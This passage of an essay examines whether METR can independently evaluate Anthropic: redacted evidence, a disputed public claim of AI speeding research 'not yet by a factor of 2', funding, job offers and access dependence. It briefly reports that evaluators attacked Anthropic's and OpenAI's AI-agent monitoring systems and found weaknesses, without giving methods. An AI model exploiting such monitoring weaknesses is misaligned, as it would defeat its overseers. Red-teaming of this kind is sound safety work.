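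Outside reviewers can also correct insiders' enthusiasm. In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, staff estimated that the company's best internal model increased their personal productivity about twelvefold on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Personal productivity gains may not speed up research by as much, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may still fail.

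METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the assessment. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

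The stated reason for the redactions may well be sincere. A method that doubles a company's pace would be valuable to its rivals, and spreading it could make AI more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous to publish rather than just commercially valuable. A third party, such as a government institute, could judge disputed redactions without publishing the material. That would be slower, and Anthropic would have to trust one more organisation with its secrets.

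### A disagreement over "a factor of 2"

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts that the company was less certain in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

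The public statement may have been true, so this is not necessarily a case of a captured safety team playing down bad news. If Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone had made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR also had several more months of data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. It differed mainly in finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

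The best clue to what went wrong is that the private version records a doubt the public version left out. If the people who wrote it had simply absorbed a reassuring outlook, we would expect them to be as confident in private as in public. The omission suggests editing, legal caution or a wish to avoid an alarming number, which are closer to restricted speech than to a change of belief. Capture is still possible, since someone who shares the company's outlook may think such a doubt not worth publishing. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know who cut the passage and why.

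A longer record would also help. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The problems included the size and wording of a staff survey, and an argument that overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. Both reports therefore leaned towards reassurance. But two reports could easily do so by chance, and even a longer run of reports might lean that way only because the company kept using one bad survey.

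METR could also be the biased one. It exists to warn people about dangerous AI, and its staff probably expect to find some. Its disagreement with Anthropic doesn't prove that it is independent either, because the finding wasn't very awkward for the company. Amodei had already warned that AI was increasingly building its successors, and investors might like to hear that Anthropic's research had doubled its pace. A finding that Anthropic's safeguards were bad enough to delay a profitable release would be stronger evidence of METR's independence.

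### Evaluators who want to be invited back

Before the assessment appeared, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that the rules for accountants would forbid many such ties. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers. METR, with about 35 employees, was also far smaller than Anthropic.

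Some of Gyges's argument about money is weaker. METR takes no payment from AI companies but does accept tokens, which give it free use of their models. Tokens are worth money, and a researcher who relies on them could become reluctant to offend the supplier. But METR receives them from several rival companies, so it would probably survive losing one. Gyges also traced a $10 million grant to a foundation funded mainly by investors in Anthropic, and suspected a tacit arrangement but could not prove one. METR has since had other money to rely on. Its *Updates* page records about $71 million in new commitments over six months of 2026, though that total doesn't identify the donors.

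Dependence on access is harder to remedy. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Suppose an evaluator values one more frank paragraph at 4 and future access at 30. If the paragraph adds a 20% chance of losing that access, the expected loss is 6, so she leaves it out. She hasn't been captured in Buiter's sense, because she still sees the problem clearly, but readers don't see the paragraph. If a contract guaranteed two thirds of the access whatever she wrote, only 10 would be at risk. The expected loss would fall to 2, and she would publish the paragraph.

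After Amodei's public promise, throwing METR out over a critical paragraph would also have embarrassed Anthropic. It is easier for a company to narrow the questions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a particular result. But knowing how a company divides its computing power would let outsiders judge its promises about safety, as the dispute over OpenAI's Superalignment team showed.

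Evaluators can also go to work for the companies they assess. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the same conflict check that person's work. Another simple precaution would be a cooling-off period that barred anyone who assesses a company from joining it for a year. METR would lose some potential recruits, because evaluators and AI companies want many of the same people.

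METR disclosed the job offer, the cancelled check and the redactions, and it criticised two of Anthropic's reports in one year. This is better evidence of independence than a clean list of donors. But such openness depends on METR's character, and the next evaluator may be less forthcoming. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which brings in some of the competition that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted. Competition helps only if the evaluators are independent of each other. If one evaluator in five becomes too friendly, independently of the others, both evaluators in a pair will be too friendly one time in 25. If they share friends, funders and an office, it could be closer to one time in five.

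### What distance would cost

Keeping evaluators and safety researchers further from the people they check could reduce capture, but Kwak admits that the close relationships that make cultural capture possible may also help people share information and cooperate. He cites the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who argued that an agency may learn more from a firm's behaviour when the two have similar goals. Similarly, company directors who get on well can work better together, but they also judge complaints against a fellow director more kindly.

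METR's work shows how much evaluators would lose without the companies' cooperation. In August, an evaluator with only public information would have known that the speed-up was below 2, but nothing about the doubts in the private version. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI later in the year, with a similar result. Staff at both companies had to give them access and explain how the systems worked, which they would have been less willing to do for someone they regarded as an enemy. The studies of bank supervision similarly found that distant supervisors were stricter but sometimes knew less.

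One way to keep the information is to separate the people who collect it from the people who judge it. A few evaluators could work inside the company, where they would befriend staff and ask questions. They would then give the evidence to colleagues who had never worked there, and those colleagues would write the conclusions and could criticize the company freely. The second group would miss some of what the first had learned in conversation, and the company would have to trust more people with confidential information. METR did this on a small scale when it had a colleague check the work of the person with the job offer. Doing it for a whole assessment would take many more evaluators than the two and a half whose time went into METR's.
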